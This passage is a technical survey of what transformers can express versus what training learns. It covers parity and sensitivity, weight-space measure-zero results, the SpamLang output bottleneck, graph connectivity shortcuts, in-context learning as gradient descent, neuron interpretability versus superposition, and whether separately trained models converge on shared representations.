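Parity has average sensitivity $n$, because flipping any bit changes the answer, while the function that returns the first bit has average sensitivity 1. Majority is sensitive only on nearly balanced strings, and its average sensitivity is of order $\sqrt{n}$. For 101 bits, the three values are 101, 1 and about 8. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$ times a power of $\log n$, so one layer can't compute parity.

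Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, connected sensitivity to the inputs with sensitivity to the *weights*. Let $T_\theta(x)$ be the output of a transformer with weights $\theta$. Its sharpness is the average squared change in the output when the weights move a distance $\rho$ in a random direction $\Delta$:

$$S_{\rho,n}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\| = \rho} \big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\big)^2.$$

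Suppose that the outputs are always $+1$ or $-1$, and that the width $d$ is more than 12 times the number of layers $L$. Then

$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\, \liminf_{n \to \infty} S_{\rho,n}(\theta) \;\geq\; \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{\mathrm{as}_n(T_\theta)}{n} - L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}.$$

The last term is negligible for wide networks, so for parity the right-hand side is close to 1, which is also the squared error of a network that outputs 0 for every string. For majority and the first bit, the ratio tends to 0, so the theorem doesn't imply that their minima are sharp. Because of the order of the limits, even a very small typical perturbation badly damages a parity transformer on long enough strings, but the theorem doesn't give the required length.

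The proof depends on layer normalisation. Since one bit in a long string has little effect on an attention average, a sensitive transformer must amplify tiny differences, and it can do so only by normalising activations whose variance is almost zero. Suppose an activation is $+0.0001$ for odd strings and $-0.0001$ for even ones, and the other activations being normalised are close to zero. Normalisation makes the two cases easy to tell apart. But if a change in the bias adds 0.001 before normalisation, the activation is positive in both cases and the distinction nearly disappears. A random change to the weights almost always has a similar effect. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) points to the feed-forward layers as another source of sharpness, because to compute parity they have to approximate an oscillating function, which has high curvature.

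### Input length and a scratchpad

Hahn and Rofin tested these predictions on small two-layer transformers. They trained each one on strings of a single length, from 4 to 30 bits, and kept only the runs that reached a very low error. For parity, sharpness rose by about 0.05 with each extra bit and approached 1 at around 30 bits. For majority, sharpness rose about 28 times more slowly, and for the first bit it hardly changed.

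Transformers can learn parity on short strings of a fixed length. In one experiment, 39 runs learned the parity of 25 bits. The default settings provide about ten million random training strings, less than a third of all strings of that length, so the networks couldn't have memorised every answer. The sharpness jumped exactly when the loss fell to zero.

A scratchpad removes the difficulty. At step $i$, the transformer writes down the parity of the first $i$ bits, which depends only on its previous answer and the next bit, so each step has a sensitivity of 2 however long the string is. Sharpness stayed low at lengths up to about 300, with no clear increase. The complexity limits on transformers don't explain this benefit, because parity is within those limits even without a scratchpad.

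Transformers also seem to favour low-sensitivity functions when they generalise. Hahn and Rofin assigned random answers to all 1,024 strings of ten bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of them, and used the trained networks' outputs to fill in the rest. The completed functions had lower average sensitivity than the original random ones. New transformers trained on the full tables reached flatter minima for the completed functions than for the originals.

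Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that their theorem describes the loss landscape, not the path of training. Training can still reach a sharp minimum, as their 25-bit runs show. Parity can also be hard for gradient descent when another measure of the landscape makes it look easy. Furman and colleagues studied parity in tree tensor networks, which combine inputs in pairs up a tree, and proved that there are no bad local minima of minimum norm. But from a certain half-learned state, any path that lowers the loss has order at least $n/2$, while gradient descent uses only first-order information.

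### How much of weight space computes parity?

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) measures the volume of weights that compute a function. It counts the strings with sensitivity zero, for which no single bit flip changes the answer, instead of using average sensitivity. Parity has no such strings, while for majority on 101 bits they make up about 84% of all strings.

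In their setting, a transformer must answer with a margin. Its output must be at least $\xi$ for yes and at most $-\xi$ for no, where $\xi$ is a positive number. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0$, and draw the weights uniformly from a bounded region. With probability 1, the transformer has at least

$$n^{\frac{d-1}{2L} - 5}$$

strings with sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length $n$. If a function has fewer than this at arbitrarily large lengths, the weights that compute it at all lengths form a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. A version of the theorem holds for some Gaussian distributions.

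The reason is again that strong amplification requires activations with almost no variance, which occur only in a small volume of weight space. Without that amplification, flipping a bit in a long string changes the output by less than $2\xi$, too little to turn a yes into a no. The result doesn't follow simply from insensitive functions being common. If we choose a function's output on each string by flipping a coin, the probability that at least one string has sensitivity zero is only about 63%.

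With width 128 and two layers, the guarantee can't begin before a length of about 200, and it may begin much later. The threshold is $n^{26.75}$, which at $n = 100$ is about $10^{53}$, but there are only about $10^{30}$ binary strings of that length.

Kövér and colleagues ran their main experiments on strings of 100 bits. They sampled hundreds of random transformers with various sizes and starting distributions, and found that most strings had a sensitivity at or near zero. Transformers they then trained on 10,000 examples of each function learned majority and the first bit perfectly but failed on parity. These experiments fit the theory but test it only loosely, because the random transformers used a small positive $\varepsilon$ and some were so large that the guarantee applies only to strings longer than 100 bits.

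When $\varepsilon$ is positive, the theoretical result implies that no weights in the bounded region can compute any non-constant function with a fixed margin once the strings are long enough. This includes majority, which transformers learn well, so the result can't explain why parity is harder. The strings may also need to be extremely long. With two layers and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the length limit in the proof contains a factor of about ten billion.

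### Does measure zero mean unlearnable?

Kövér and colleagues call functions below the threshold "provably unlearnable", but their theorem concerns random weights before training. To extend it to trained models, they offer a Bayesian argument that no amount of data can give positive probability to a set of weights that had probability zero before training. They acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian inference, and cite work that links the volume of solutions to generalisation.

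The minima of a loss often have measure zero too, as in the bowl-shaped loss discussed earlier. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}w^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies $w$ by 0.9, so training gets arbitrarily close to the minimum at 0 but never reaches it. The argument therefore needs two more premises: that finitely many steps can't reach a solution exactly, and that getting close to one isn't good enough.

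The first premise can fail. With a learning rate of exactly 1, gradient descent on this loss jumps to zero in one step from every starting point. But in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025) proved that, for almost all learning rates, the set of starting points that one step takes into a given set of measure zero also has measure zero. Applying the result repeatedly extends it to any finite number of steps. It covers SGD and networks with fully connected, convolutional or attention layers.

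So if the starting weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, plain SGD has probability zero of landing exactly on a solution. The theorem doesn't cover the $\pm 1$ starting weights that helped ordinary networks learn parity, because they come from a finite set. Nor does it cover the optimiser Adam, which these researchers used in one form or another, and layer normalisation with $\varepsilon = 0$ would need a further argument. Computers store weights with finite precision, so the settings they can store also form a finite set. That set has measure zero, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't rule out any of those settings.

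Whether weights close to a parity solution also compute parity depends on the input length. At one fixed length, a network that computes parity with some margin still does so after a small enough change to its weights. These solutions therefore have positive volume, which is why training can find parity on 25 bits. The weights that compute parity at *every* length, however, have measure zero. Under the theorem's assumptions, an SGD-trained transformer will therefore almost surely fail at parity on long enough strings, though it may learn parity perfectly at the lengths it trains on.

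### The first-bit function

The first-bit function has no strings with sensitivity zero, because flipping the first bit always changes the answer. The measure-zero theorem therefore rules it out along with parity. Transformers still learn it reliably at 100 bits, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the theorem applies only to long enough strings.

Chiang and Cholak had already seen this kind of failure when they trained transformers on the first-bit function with short strings and tested them on strings of length 1,000. Transformers trained at length 10 did hardly better than chance, probably because attention to the first position becomes diluted in longer strings. If a head gives the first position a score of 5 and every other position 0, the first position gets $e^5/(e^5 + n - 1)$ of the attention, which is 94% for $n = 10$ but only 13% for $n = 1{,}000$.

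Multiplying the attention scores by $\log n$ prevents this dilution. With this change, the transformers learned the first-bit function perfectly from every training length, including 10. It also slightly improved English-to-Vietnamese translation after training on sentences of up to 20 tokens, raising the score on longer sentences from 11.4 to 12.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Hahn and Rofin's theorem implies that the same change, at least in the first layer, doesn't remove the difficulty with parity.

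### Which theory predicts training?

| Function | Computable with two layers | Average sensitivity | Strings with sensitivity zero | Training at 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Yes | $n$ | None | Failed |
| Majority | Yes | Order $\sqrt{n}$ | Most | Succeeded |
| First bit | Yes | 1 | None | Succeeded |

Expressivity doesn't distinguish these functions. Counting the strings with sensitivity zero groups the first-bit function with parity, and that grouping is a better guide to what happens at great lengths than at 100 bits. Average sensitivity, which determines the bound on sharpness, matches the training results.

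Hahn and Rofin explain why theories of expressivity tend to miss the difference between what transformers can compute and what they learn. Suppose we read a string from left to right and mark each 1 at which more than half of the string's 1s have appeared, including that one. The string has an odd number of 1s exactly when more than half of them are marked. With five 1s, the third, fourth and fifth are marked, which is more than half. With four, only the third and fourth are marked, which is exactly half. Parity is therefore one majority nested inside another, so any class of functions that contains majority and allows this kind of nesting must also contain parity. But training may fail to learn the combination even if it can learn each part. Each majority contributes a sensitivity of order $\sqrt{n}$, and together they give $n$.

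The prediction is specific to transformers. Recurrent networks learn parity easily and generalise to longer strings. Hahn and Rofin prove their theorem for transformers in which every position can attend to every other, and leave open whether the same limits hold when each position can attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models.

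## Experiments and inspections where a solution was known to exist

The parity experiments compared trained transformers with weights that someone had already shown to work. Researchers have done the same for several other tasks, with mixed results. If training arrives at the known solution, that solution is reachable with that architecture, data and optimiser. Comparing the weights, or the outputs on unfamiliar inputs, gives better evidence of a match, because different algorithms can give the same answers on an ordinary test set. If the trained model fails, the cause can't be a lack of expressivity, but it could be the data, the optimiser or the length of training. A model may also succeed by finding a different solution.

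### A language with one rule

In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) designed an artificial language, SpamLang, to separate what a language model can express from what it can learn. Every text in SpamLang is a single symbol repeated, so the first symbol determines the rest.

A language model's last layer stores a vector $w_v$ for each of the $V$ symbols in its vocabulary. It compares them with the final hidden state $h$, a list of $D$ numbers, and gives symbol $v$ the probability

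$$p_v = \frac{e^{w_v \cdot h}}{\sum_u e^{w_u \cdot h}}.$$

A hand-built solution to SpamLang places the $V$ vectors at different points on a circle of radius 1 and has the rest of the network output $\alpha$ times the vector of the symbol it has just read. That symbol then has the highest score. As $\alpha$ grows, its probability approaches 1 and the loss approaches 0. Two dimensions are therefore enough for a vocabulary of any size.

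The circle is impractical for large vocabularies. With 131,072 symbols, the scores of neighbours on the circle differ by only about $10^{-9}\alpha$, so $\alpha$ would have to be in the billions. But the models that Godey and Artzi trained had a width of 576, which allows a solution with a much smaller $\alpha$. If each symbol has a random vector of length 1, the inner product of two different vectors is typically about 0.04, and $\alpha = 20$ is enough to give the right symbol a probability of about 0.9996.

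Godey and Artzi trained transformers with 106 million parameters, not counting the symbol vectors, on 41 million symbols of SpamLang. With the smallest vocabulary of 1,024 symbols, the models learned the language at most learning rates. Larger vocabularies made training slower and more sensitive to the learning rate, and none of the rates they tried worked properly with the largest vocabulary of 131,072 symbols. When they gave each model one symbol to continue, the model with 16,384 symbols repeated it correctly. The model with 32,768 kept inserting other symbols, and the model with 131,072 lost the original symbol almost immediately.

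They blame a *gradient bottleneck* at the output layer. Take four symbols with the vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, and suppose the model gives each a probability of 1/4. If the first symbol is correct, the loss falls fastest when the four scores change in the proportions $(3, -1, -1, -1)$. But the earlier layers can change the scores only through the two numbers in $h$. The gradient moves $h$ towards $(1,0)$, which changes the scores in the proportions $(1, 0, -1, 0)$. The correct symbol's score rises, but two of the three wrong scores don't change.

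A correction with $V$ numbers has to reach the earlier layers through only $D$ numbers, where $D$ is the model's width. If the output vectors are random, the part that gets through is about $\sqrt{D/V}$ times as long as the original. For a width of 576, that is 75% with 1,024 symbols and less than 7% with 131,072.

In language models from five families, including GPT-2 and Llama 3, Godey and Artzi found that the lost part has 95–99% of the length of the full gradient. The surviving part still has 14–31% of that length, because the two parts are perpendicular and their lengths add as squares. But a step along the surviving part reduced the loss far less than an equally long step along the full gradient.

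The SpamLang experiment doesn't fully isolate this cause, because larger vocabularies also left less data for each symbol. The training set had 640,000 texts of 64 symbols each. The number of texts per symbol fell from about 625 with a vocabulary of 1,024 symbols to about five with 131,072. Godey and Artzi note that every symbol still appeared about 300 times, but nearly all of these were repeats within the same few texts.

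One result suggests that scarce data isn't the whole explanation. In some runs, the model used the same vectors to read symbols as to predict them. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so such a model mainly has to learn to pass its input through to its output, which is the same rule for every symbol. These runs did no better. But every attempt to relieve the bottleneck, such as pushing the output vectors towards being perpendicular, slowed training, so Godey and Artzi couldn't show that removing it would restore learning.

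They also trained eight models with about 2 billion parameters on ordinary web text, varying only the number of dimensions that the output layer could use. The model with 4,096 dimensions reached the 32-dimension model's final loss with a sixteenth as much data. But an output layer with fewer dimensions can also express fewer probability distributions, so this comparison mixes the two effects that SpamLang was meant to separate.

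### Connected or not?

Sometimes different training data is enough to make a model find the known solution. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to tell which pairs of nodes in a graph have a path between them. A graph is a network of points, called nodes, joined by lines, called edges. The model receives a matrix $A$ with a 1 for every pair of nodes that share an edge and for each node paired with itself, and it must answer yes or no for every pair.

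Powers of the matrix $A$ solve the problem, because the entry of $A^k$ for two nodes is positive exactly when one node can be reached from the other in at most $k$ steps. Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can use this method on any graph with a diameter of at most $3^L$. The diameter here is the largest number of steps needed to get between any two connected nodes.

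The reach triples because attention multiplies the network's internal matrix $h$ by itself twice, as $(hh^\top)h$. If $h$ records which nodes are within $k$ steps of each other, the first product links nodes up to $2k$ steps apart and the second extends this to $3k$. Starting from single edges, successive layers reach 3, 9 and then 27 steps. Ye and colleagues also proved that this limit is exact for models with no negative weights, so any such model with $L$ layers fails on some graph of diameter $3^L + 1$.

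Researchers trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes, in which each pair had an edge with probability 0.08. On new graphs of the same kind, the models nearly always got every pair right. But they got almost no graphs entirely right when the nodes formed two separate chains of ten. Two layers should be enough for these graphs, because no two nodes in a chain are more than nine steps apart. The models also failed on two separate groups of ten in which every node had an edge to every other node in its group. Adding layers and searching over the training settings didn't help.

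The models had learned a shortcut based on counting edges. A node in these random graphs has about 1.5 edges on average, and the nodes with more edges tend to belong to one large cluster. Two nodes with several edges each are therefore probably connected. In the two chains, every node except the ends has two edges, so the count can't show which chain a node belongs to.

Ye and colleagues analysed the simplified model to explain why training favours the shortcut. If its weights are non-negative and each layer treats all nodes alike, the weights in every layer split into two parts. One passes information between neighbours, which is how the model computes powers of $A$. The other combines edge counts from across the graph.

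Suppose a two-layer model is trained on a graph in which two connected nodes are twelve steps apart. The neighbour part can't reach that far, so only the edge-count part can reduce the loss on this pair, and training strengthens it. If no training graph has a diameter above nine, the neighbour part can find every connection by itself. The edge-count part then increases the loss by linking nodes in separate clusters. Ye and colleagues proved that it shrinks to zero if this increase outweighs any reduction in loss it provides on connected graphs.

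This suggests removing the graphs that are too hard for the model from the training data. When Ye and colleagues trained a one-layer simplified model only on graphs with a diameter of at most 3, the neighbour part's share of the squared weights rose to nearly 100%. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on graphs with a diameter of at most 9 learned to handle the two chains. They measured the split in the weights only in simplified models, so the evidence that the ordinary transformer learned the algorithm is its success on unfamiliar graphs.

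Graphs that are too easy cause a different problem. One-layer models trained only on graphs with diameters up to 2 didn't generalise to longer chains, although they had the capacity to handle a diameter of 3. Including a few training graphs beyond this capacity did no harm, and a simplified model could still be perfect on the chains if the neighbour part had more than about 90% of the squared weights.

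The original failure on the chains is therefore weak evidence about whether gradient descent can find the algorithm. Any claim about what a network can learn has to specify the training data, just as it has to specify the starting weights in the parity experiments.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that attention can do this by taking a step of gradient descent on a small model fitted to the examples.

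Suppose that the prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new input $x$, and that we want to fit a linear model $y = Wx$. Starting from $W = 0$, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives $W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$. The prediction for the new input is then

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i \cdot x).$$

Attention can compute this sum directly. The score for each example is $x_i \cdot x$, its similarity to the new input, and attention collects $y_i$ from it. For example, with the points $(1, 3)$ and $(-0.5, -1.5)$ from the line $y = 3x$, $\eta = 1$ and a new input of 0.5, the sum is $3 \times 0.5 + (-1.5) \times (-0.25) = 1.875$, and half of that is about 0.94. The right answer is 1.5, and further steps would get closer to it. The construction leaves out the softmax, which normally turns attention scores into positive weights that add up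 to 1.

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single attention layer of this kind. Each prompt contained ten examples of a new random linear function of ten variables, and the layer was trained only to predict the function's output for an eleventh input. Its predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step with the best learning rate.

Similar predictions could still come from different algorithms, so the researchers also compared the weights. After correcting for a difference in scale that has no effect on the output, they found that the trained weights closely matched the constructed ones and that the average of the two sets worked equally well. The trained layer also made the same errors as gradient descent when the inputs were larger than any in training. When they applied the layer repeatedly, with a smaller step size, the loss fell just as it did for repeated gradient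 steps. For one layer and one task, this is about as strong as evidence gets that a trained model uses the constructed algorithm.

The match was looser for deeper models. Trained models with several layers did better than one ordinary gradient step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues accounted for this with a modified algorithm that also transforms the inputs between steps. With five layers, they had to tune ten numbers to make the algorithm fit, and the trained and constructed weights could no longer be averaged without increasing the loss. They had predicted the single-layer solution in advance, but they arrived at the modified algorithm after seeing what the trained models did. Trained models with softmax and layer normalisation, as in standard transformers, still resembled gradient descent, though less closely.

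They describe the trained models as mesa-optimisers, in the sense of *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The term fits the single layer only loosely, because that layer computes one weighted sum and doesn't search through alternatives. They also suggest that language models learn in context by similar mechanisms, but expect their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

### Do language models do the same?

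Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that most of this work studies small models trained on one family of tasks in one fixed format, whereas a language model is trained to predict ordinary text and acquires in-context learning along the way. They separate the claim that *some* weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent from the claim that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. They tested the second claim mainly on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

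The simplest test was to change the order of the examples. Gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order doesn't affect the result. When the researchers put eight examples of a news classification task in ten different orders, the language model's output probabilities varied considerably. The probabilities varied less when the researchers instead trained the model on the examples with SGD or Adam, whose results can depend on order.

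They also compared the outputs directly. They gave the model one to eight examples in a prompt, and separately trained it on the same examples for 200 passes and tested it without them. In one version they trained all the weights, and in others only one attention matrix in a middle or late layer. They then counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched. The prompted model's outputs overlapped less with the further-trained model's outputs than with its own outputs when the examples were in a different order. Prompting also usually gave better accuracy. On the news task, further training on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, compared with 69% for 512 examples.

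These results are good evidence against the claim that in-context learning is equivalent to training the whole model on the prompt. They are weaker evidence against the kind of mechanism that von Oswald and colleagues built, which takes a few training steps on a small linear model inside the network. Even if a network contained such a mechanism, training its real weights for two hundred passes could produce different outputs from in-context learning. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test every part of the network that might serve as the hidden model.

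Another of their arguments compares how sparse the weights are. At LLaMA's size, the constructed matrices that compute attention scores would be more than 99.99% zeros, while LLaMA's actual matrices are much less sparse. But this comparison depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the axes of the activations and adjusting the weights to match can turn a matrix of mostly zeros into one with hardly any, without changing the scores. A more telling difference is that the construction divides by the number of examples, which is fixed in the small experiments but varies in real prompts.

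*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context by *kernel* gradient descent, which uses similarities between examples. This would extend the account beyond linear functions. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence remained an open hypothesis for pretrained language models, and because of their tests, the burden of proof now falls on anyone who asserts it.

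### More directions than dimensions

The random vectors that solve SpamLang illustrate the geometry behind superposition. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions, but vastly more *nearly* perpendicular ones.

To see this, make each vector by setting every coordinate to $1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ at the toss of a coin. The inner product of two such vectors is the average of $d$ random signs, and the probability that its size exceeds $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Among $N$ vectors there are fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs. So if $N$ is at most $e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$, there is some chance that no pair exceeds $\varepsilon$, which proves that such a set exists. For $\varepsilon = 0.2$, where every pair is within 12 degrees of perpendicular, this guarantees at least:

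| Dimensions | Nearly perpendicular directions |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22,000 |
| 2,000 | 480 million |
| 4,000 | $2 \times 10^{17}$ |

Doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of nearly perpendicular directions available, so a network could give each of millions of features its own direction in a layer of a few thousand units. Because these directions overlap slightly, active features interfere with one another. In 1,000 dimensions, one active feature typically adds an error of about 0.03 to the reading of another, and a hundred together add about 0.3, so the scheme works best when few features are active at once.

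In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found that small trained networks can use superposition. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one that had to store 400 features using 30 neurons (hidden units). In the simplest cases, the networks arranged features in regular shapes, such as five features at the corners of a pentagon in two dimensions.

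The pentagon shows how this works and how it goes wrong. When one feature is active, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31, and the other two readings are $-0.81$. A bias of $-0.31$ followed by a ReLU sets every feature to 0 except the active one, which comes out as 0.69. But when two features that aren't neighbours are active together, both come out as 0, and the feature between them comes out as 0.31 although it is absent. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this error with a network that mistakes "dog" and "heart" together for "apple".

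These experiments show that training can produce superposition when a network has to reconstruct many rare features from too few neurons. A larger model trained on images or text doesn't have to reconstruct a fixed list of features, so training may produce a different solution when neurons are limited. Until recently, the main reason to think that larger models also used superposition was that many of their neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things.

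### Looking at the neurons again

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread those neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the original examples in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026).

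Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. In smaller versions of the improved network, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but didn't combine unrelated things. The toy networks dealt with limited space differently.

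According to Cammarata, neurons in language models start with one meaning and gain related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

Two other studies followed in November. Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published more detailed measurements, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output, as well as what makes them fire. The three studies measured different things:

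| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | How many jobs a neuron in Qwen3-32B has, counting positive and negative activations separately | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% aren't yet understood |
| Tigges and colleagues | How much the loss of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rises without the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations | 2.9% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Whether a short description of a neuron predicts if it fires in a passage, compared with random text | 95% accuracy |
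| Shone and Dunlap | How often a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% of sampled cases or fewer |

Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to have two unrelated jobs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John". A researcher who inspected only its inputs would count it as evidence for superposition, but not one who inspected its outputs.

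Cammarata warns that the 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have a single role or one dominant role, but they accept that some have several unrelated roles. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton could be right even if each neuron has a single role, because someone can know what every part of a machine does without knowing how the machine works.

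The finding that most activations are dispensable came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed grew about twentyfold, because the larger models have many more neurons. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, an explanation of one prediction may have to cover more of them as models grow.

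### Where superposition may remain

Even if each neuron has a single job, there may be superposition elsewhere in a transformer. Each position in the text has a list of activations, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. It usually has far fewer dimensions than the total number of neurons across all layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in this stream but not in the neurons of the feed-forward layers, partly because the stream has much more need for compression and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

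A model with 131,072 symbols and a width of 576 can't give every symbol an output vector perpendicular to all the others, so the stream has to be crowded in this respect. Because this is an impossibility theorem, it applies to trained models without any experiment, whatever their weights are. The theorem doesn't show that the stream also holds huge numbers of more abstract features, which depends on what training produces.

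Crowding in the stream could make a network hard to read even if all its neurons were clear. Neurons in one layer affect neurons in later layers through the stream, so overlapping directions can create connections between unrelated neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections *interference weights* if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They trained a one-layer transformer to study them and scored each connection by how strongly it affects the output and whether it helps. Unlike Cammarata, they start from the view that neurons have mixed meanings. But they expect interference weights even between perfectly interpretable features, so the two sides could agree about the neurons and still disagree about how easy the connections are to read.

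## Whether separately trained models converge on the same representation

Two networks can compute exactly the same function with quite different activations, even if each has only two linear layers. Take a network whose first layer, $W_1$, passes two inputs through unchanged, and whose second layer is $W_2$ below. Inserting an invertible matrix $T$ and its inverse between the layers changes nothing in the output, because $(W_2T)(T^{-1}W_1) = W_2W_1$. For example, let

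$$W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad T^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2T = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -5 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Input | Hidden activity, first network | Hidden activity, second network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = (1, 0)$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| $b = (0, 1)$ | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
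| $c = (3, 0)$ | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (6, 3) |

In the first network, $a$ and $b$ are each other's nearest neighbours, and the nearest to $c$ is $a$. In the second, $b$ and $c$ are each other's nearest neighbours, and the nearest to $a$ is $c$. So each of the three inputs has a different nearest neighbour in the second network than in the first, although the two networks give the same output for every possible input.

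A ReLU between the layers would rule out most choices of $T$, but one can still multiply a unit's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing the function. The function alone therefore doesn't determine the representation. To find out whether trained models share a representation, researchers have to measure the models' representations or prove something about training.

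### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and captions correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that larger and more broadly trained models more closely represent the reality that produces them.

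To compare a vision model with a language model, they took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each item they found the ten others whose pictures were closest in the vision model's activations, and the ten whose captions were closest in the language model's. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. (For the two small networks above, with one neighbour each, it is 0.)

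Better language models agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also agreed more with one another. But the highest score between language and vision was about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten, where chance would give 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to be able to express the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also have a theorem for an idealised world. In contrastive learning, a model learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. The loss is lowest when the inner product of two representations is

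$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur together. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for captions. Both models then have the same inner products, up to a constant.

This result describes minimisers of the loss, so it leaves open whether training finds them. Its one-to-one condition also fails in practice, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, because captions omit most of what is in a picture. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates the claim that models' representations agree from the claim that they are approaching reality, and the scores measure only the first.

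### Agreement that comes from size

Larger models can score higher on similarity measures for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two such reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

Width, the number of activations per layer, affects similarity measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the inner products between items in one model with those in the other. A score of 1 means the two sets of inner products are proportional. Unrelated models ought to score 0, but if their activations are independent Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions, the score for $n$ items is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 items, that is 0.5 for a width of 1,024 and 0.89 for a width of 8,192. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers this baseline, but the baseline still rises with width.

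Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers usually don't know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions, so that each picture goes with the wrong one, and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times and take the score $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. The calibrated score is

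$$\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},$$

or 0 if the original score $s$ is below $\tau$. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if $\tau$ is 0.5, but stays close to 0.6 if $\tau$ is 0.01.

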